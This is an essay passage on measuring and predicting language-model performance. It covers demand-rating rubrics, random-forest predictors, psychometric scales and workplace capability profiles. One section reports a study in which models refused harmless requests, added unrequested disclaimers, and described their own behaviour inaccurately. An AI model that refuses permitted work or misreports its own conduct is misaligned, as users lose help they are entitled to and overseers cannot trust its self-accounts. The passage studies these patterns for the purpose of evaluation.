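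The volume rating deals with a problem from the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, where small errors add up over a long solution. An exercise with ten simple sums that only counts as correct when all ten are right is harder than a single sum, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. So it should get a higher rating for volume and the same rating for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. People can apply the rubrics, but not to that many questions, so OpenAI's GPT-4o produced all 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and then agreed on consensus ratings. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random ratings. If random ratings are spread evenly over six levels, 0.83 corresponds to a standard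 deviation between raters of about 0.7 levels.

The ratings are useful even before any model takes the test, because they show what a benchmark requires. A civil service examination that supposedly measures logical reasoning also depends considerably on several other abilities. Three benchmarks on reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish good models from very good ones.

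### From right answers to an ability level

A model that fails a chemistry question may lack the chemistry or the mathematics it requires. To estimate one ability, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level. They calculate the share the model got right at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve, which falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.

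Llama 3.1 405B, for example, got 62% of nearly 3,800 natural-science questions right, and its curve gives an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the model would still get the same share right at each level of difficulty.

An invented example shows how an ability level leads to a prediction. Suppose a model's chance of success is

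P = 1 / (1 + exp(2(*d* − θ)))

where *d* is the demand of the question and θ is the model's ability. With an ability of 3.2, the model has a 92% chance at demand 2 and a 17% chance at demand 4. If a tool raises its ability to 4.2, its chance at demand 4 becomes 60%. The formula also shows how much an error in the ratings matters. A question with a true demand of 3.2 gives the original model a 50% chance, but if the raters put it 0.7 levels too high, the formula predicts only 20%.

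Only the difference between demand and ability matters here, so the model would also reach 60% if its ability stayed at 3.2 and the tool lowered the demand from 4 to 3. Results on other questions can show whether the tool is better described as raising ability or lowering demand. A general improvement in quantitative reasoning should help with every question that requires it, while a calculator helps with long division but not with deciding which numbers to divide. If the tool helps with only some of the questions at level 4, no single value of θ describes the model with the tool.

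In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that they fit the steepness of each curve, whereas the example above fixes it at 2. They also add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume that every model fails, and define ability as the area under the curve, partly to avoid negative abilities. When the curve is steep, as in the example, this area matches the level at which the model gets half the questions right, which is 3.2. But if the steepness were 0.3, the model's ability would be about 4.3, even though it would still get half the questions right at level 3.2 and only 44% at level 4.

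### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues make their main predictions with random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than with these curves. They train a separate forest for each model. Each forest uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that its model will answer correctly.

They did this for 15 models: six OpenAI models (from the early babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1), five Llama models from Meta, and four Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they fine-tuned a Llama model to predict success from the question's text, and trained another random forest on averaged word vectors, lists of numbers that represent word meanings.

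The table gives results as AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| New to the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
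| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, a predictor trained on the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, though it took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. It did better on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, its predicted probabilities were also off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Few of the human tests given to AI come with evidence of this kind.

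These figures may still slightly overstate how well the method predicts, because each one pools questions from many benchmarks. Suppose a model gets 90% on an easy benchmark and 30% on a hard one of the same size. A predictor that could identify the easier benchmark, but couldn't tell the questions within each benchmark apart, would have an AUROC of about 0.81. It would help somebody choose which of the two kinds of work to give the model, but not predict which questions of one kind the model will get wrong. Separate figures for each benchmark would show how much of the result comes from telling benchmarks apart and how much from telling apart the questions within them.

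Another check is how much the ratings of ability contribute to the predictions. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, so length, familiarity and the number of options predict success on existing benchmarks fairly well. On new benchmarks its score fell to 0.644, while a predictor without those three ratings scored 0.731. The ratings of ability and knowledge therefore seem to provide most of the information that helps predict success on new benchmarks.

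The choice of abilities matters too. Zhou and colleagues also combined abilities and demands with a simple formula that needs no trained predictor. The formula reached 0.757 with their own rubrics and 0.700 with Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort tasks from remembering to creating.

### Can a profile settle disputes about reasoning?

One of the 15 models, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, got 90.5% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so people could cite the same model as proof either that AI can reason or that it can't.

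The profiles explain the difference. The model's abilities were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while the hard olympiad problems demand about 4 and sometimes 5. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), both sides of the debate are partly right because they are talking about different levels of difficulty.

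The olympiad problems make several demands at once, which helps explain why the model scored only 13.3% when a model with these abilities should get more than half of the questions right at demand 4. If a problem requires three abilities and the model has a 55% chance of meeting each demand, independently of the others, it will solve only 17% of such problems. Missing knowledge can also lower a score. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, demands less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems but more knowledge of natural and applied science. The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA and 61.8% on those olympiad problems.

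This settles arguments in which two people quote different benchmarks, but not the dispute over letter-string analogies. A rater might score an unfamiliar alphabet as more atypical, and a predictor could then correctly predict that GPT-3 will do worse, but that result would fit either side's view of what counts as reasoning by analogy.

Some parts of the profiles are also based on little data. Zhou and colleagues were surprised that reasoning models did better than others at questions about what people think and want, but only about 300 questions contributed to that result.

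### Does the method depend on a population?

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as independent of any population, which the usual methods in psychology are not. Item response theory, for example, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of who answered which questions correctly. This works well for people, who change slowly as a group, but if 30% of last year's models could answer a question and 90% of this year's can, the question's estimated difficulty depends on which models are in the table. The results of factor analysis also depend on which models are included. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities in language models in 2023, while Ilić and Gignac found one in 2024, probably because they sampled different models.

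The general scales have the advantage that adding a new model doesn't change other models' scores, because each model's ability depends on its own answers and on the ratings. The mix of questions in the battery still affects scores somewhat, as Zhou and colleagues concede, because most questions make several demands and the choice of questions for measuring one ability depends on how those demands occur together.

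The scales also depend on people. According to the supplement, a question belongs at level *l* if a sample of 10ˡ people would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who gets it right. If each person succeeds with probability *p*, this means

1 − (1 − *p*)^(10ˡ) > 0.95

Level 1 requires *p* to be at least about 26%, level 2 about 3%, and level 4 about 0.03%. These levels don't change when a company releases a new model, but they refer to a human population.

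The raters don't seem to have applied this definition literally, and GPT-4o didn't test any samples of people. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the story about Sally and her marble may be level 4 for understanding other minds. Young children can pass that test, so nearly every adult should too, which would put it at level 0 under the definition. The levels probably depend more on the descriptions and examples in the rubrics than on any count of people. This makes it hard to accept the claim that they form a ratio scale, on which level 4 would be twice as demanding as level 2, but they can still be good enough for prediction.

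Zhou and colleagues drew their list of abilities from research on people, animals and AI, and left out some human constructs, such as working memory, that they considered uninformative for machines. They acknowledge that any such list reflects a culture. They also want people to understand the results, which is a reason to keep familiar concepts. Even if a list of nameless statistical factors predicted better, it would be less useful to someone who has to explain why a system failed.

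Using a language model as the rater could make the predictions circular, especially as the rater, GPT-4o, was also one of the 15 models. If it had rated questions as demanding because it would get them wrong, its own results should have been unusually easy to predict. They were the easiest of all, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. But they were also the easiest to predict with the two predictors that didn't use its ratings, so the ratings are probably not the reason.

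Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) answer the objection in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They argue that the concern is partly removed because the rater only classifies questions, using rubrics that contain the judgment of human experts. This seems right, but it doesn't help where the experts and the rater are wrong in the same way, for instance because both judge a question by how a person would approach it.

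### When the same question is hard for different reasons

A human rater would probably give low ratings to both repeating three digits and reversing them, although the *CogBattery* models had much more trouble with reversing them. The phone-book task is a harder case for the general scales. A rater might well give it the same scores whether the name comes before or after the list, but Jelassi and colleagues found that in a similar task this order could decide which architecture did better. No predictor can learn the effect of order from identical ratings. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that two phrasings of a question would typically get the same ratings even if a model answers one correctly and the other wrongly.

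The paper presents the method as suitable for other architectures, but it tested only language models from three families, none of them known to be a state-space or diffusion model. The most useful ratings differed even among these families. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models, but it wasn't in the top ten for the models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. A separate predictor for each model can adjust to such differences if the ratings contain the relevant information.

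The ratings may predict the performance of newer systems less accurately, judging by the results for reasoning models. On benchmarks the predictor had not been trained on, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o, but 0.71 for o1 and about 0.70 for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Zhou and colleagues think the battery has too few hard questions to show where these models fail, which is plausible, since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly. If they are right, adding harder questions should make o1 as predictable as GPT-4o. If o1 remains less predictable, the ratings may not capture something about how reasoning models work.

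A shortage of hard questions also makes estimates of high ability uncertain. Suppose a model gets 80% right at level 5, the highest level tested. Its curve would fall to 50% at level 5.7 if its steepness were 2, but at level 7.8 if its steepness were 0.5. Both figures are extrapolations beyond the questions the model was given. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide questions now at level 5 or above into levels 5 to 10. The scale has no upper limit, but a battery of questions can still become too easy as models improve, and all 15 models tested date from early 2025 or before.

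Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) have since applied the rubrics to new material in *Scales++*, to estimate a model's score on a benchmark without running all of it. They had GPT-4o rate the questions on 16 of the scales, then picked a small set that covered the range of demands. Earlier methods needed results from hundreds or thousands of other models to choose the questions. With 0.25% of the questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, they estimated full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. With 2% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the error was 2.9 points. These results are good evidence that the ratings capture something useful about questions outside the original battery. However, the task is easier than predicting results on an entirely new benchmark, because the model first answers some of the benchmark's questions.

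### A questionnaire written for models

Instead of rating tasks, a researcher can ask models about themselves and derive traits from their answers. Juan Manuel Contreras did this in June 2026 in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about behaviour that human questionnaires don't cover, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of 240 of the items left him with 100 items and five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

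To see whether the traits depended on the choice of models, he repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer's models each time. At least 90% of the items stayed with their original trait. Verbosity, the least stable trait, changed a great deal without OpenAI's four models (its congruence with the original fell to .611).

The test of behaviour went worse. Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers for the same five traits. Three language models, acting as judges, rated all 2,500 answers. The human ratings agreed reasonably well with the judges' ratings, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09.

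Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, and people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Noise in the human ratings can't explain such weak agreement, because it would still have allowed correlations of .55 to .78. Verbosity had the highest correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings, at .40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

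Personality questionnaires designed for people had shown a similar gap, possibly because they used human traits. Contreras's result makes that explanation less likely, since the traits in his questionnaire came from models. It also shows that factors with good statistical properties don't guarantee useful predictions. If a questionnaire can't predict how the models it was developed on answer ordinary requests, there is little reason to trust it with a new kind of model. Contreras doesn't claim that his questionnaire can predict those answers. He offers it as a way to study how training shapes models' descriptions of themselves.

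His results also show a risk of relying on language models as raters. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but at only .18 with the human ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire against the model judges alone would have concluded that it measured responsiveness well. GPT-4o's demand ratings are better supported because people rated some of the same questions and mostly agreed.

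The questionnaire measures tendencies, while the general scales measure abilities, so they don't compete directly. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the general scales, who admits he is probably biased in their favour, writes that he looks forward to extending them to tendencies. Contreras's results suggest that this extension should use observed behaviour.

### Profiles for workplace tasks

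A percentage score hides which ability a system lacks, but the pattern of its successes can reveal it. In this invented example, a system takes four tests that place different demands on memory and arithmetic:

| Memory demand | Arithmetic demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Pass |
| 4 | 1 | Pass |
| 1 | 4 | Fail |
| 4 | 4 | Fail |

The system passes half the tests, and the pattern of passes and failures suggests that arithmetic is the problem. With real data the pattern is less clear, so in 2023 John Burden and his co-workers used Bayesian inference to estimate a system's abilities. They began with a range of possible ability levels and gave more weight to the levels that made the observed results likely. The method also predicts how the system will perform on combinations of demands it hasn't been tested on.

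In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied the idea to the workplace. Employers can assume that an adult they hire remembers yesterday's instructions and understands that a colleague may not know something, but they can't assume this about an AI system. Prunty and colleagues therefore chose 18 basic capabilities, covering memory, control of attention and action, objects and space, and dealing with other people. They included working memory, which Zhou and colleagues had considered uninformative for machines. When designing the levels, they were guided by how many people would reach each one, with level 1 for what most adults can manage and level 5 for what only a small minority can.

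They rated questions from existing benchmarks on these capabilities and inferred profiles for six AI systems. They first checked the calculation on simulated agents whose capabilities they had set. Recovering the right values shows that the inference works when its assumptions are true, but not that a real system has these 18 capabilities, or that a question requiring one of them from a person also requires it from the system.

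For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees in six fields judged how important each capability was for their work. Asking them about their work rather than about AI was sensible, because they know their jobs better than the abilities of a new AI system, and their answers don't become outdated when a company releases another model. Rating the work on the same scale of demands as the benchmark questions would have been better still, but Prunty and colleagues considered that impractical for whole organisations.

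However, weighting abilities by their importance to a job doesn't account for the minimum level of each that the job requires. Suppose communication has a weight of 80% and memory 20%. A system with levels of 5 and 1 gets a weighted average of 4.2, and one with levels of 4 and 4 gets 4.0. If the job requires a memory level of at least 3, the first system is the wrong choice despite its higher score. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using the scores to decide where to run a pilot, not to replace one.

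They also found that different kinds of work relied on much the same core capabilities. If the weights for two jobs are nearly equal, the method will rank the systems in nearly the same order for both, even if one job is much harder for AI. To check for this, a company could pilot the systems on activities with high and low suitability scores and see whether the scores predict where the systems do well.

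### Trying the scales on a new architecture

Researchers can use existing AI systems to test whether demand ratings carry over from one kind of system to another. They could take a transformer and a state-space model of similar size and training, as Jelassi and colleagues did with Pythia and Mamba, and fix the ratings of all the questions before running either model. They would then train one predictor for each model on the same questions and test both on benchmarks that neither predictor had seen.

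If the ratings predicted both models about equally well, they would describe something that affects performance in both designs. If the AUROC were 0.75 for the transformer and 0.55 for the state-space model, the scales would need more ratings, such as how much of a text a system has to keep in memory before it reaches the question. Including two versions of some questions, one with the crucial information first and one with it last, would show directly whether the current ratings miss this.

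She should also train a predictor on the transformer's answers and use it unchanged for the state-space model. Zhou and colleagues trained a single predictor for all 15 of their models, and it worked about as well as the separate ones, but its training data included answers from every model. Leaving one architecture out of that data would be a much harder test. An evaluator faces the same situation when a new kind of system has no results yet.
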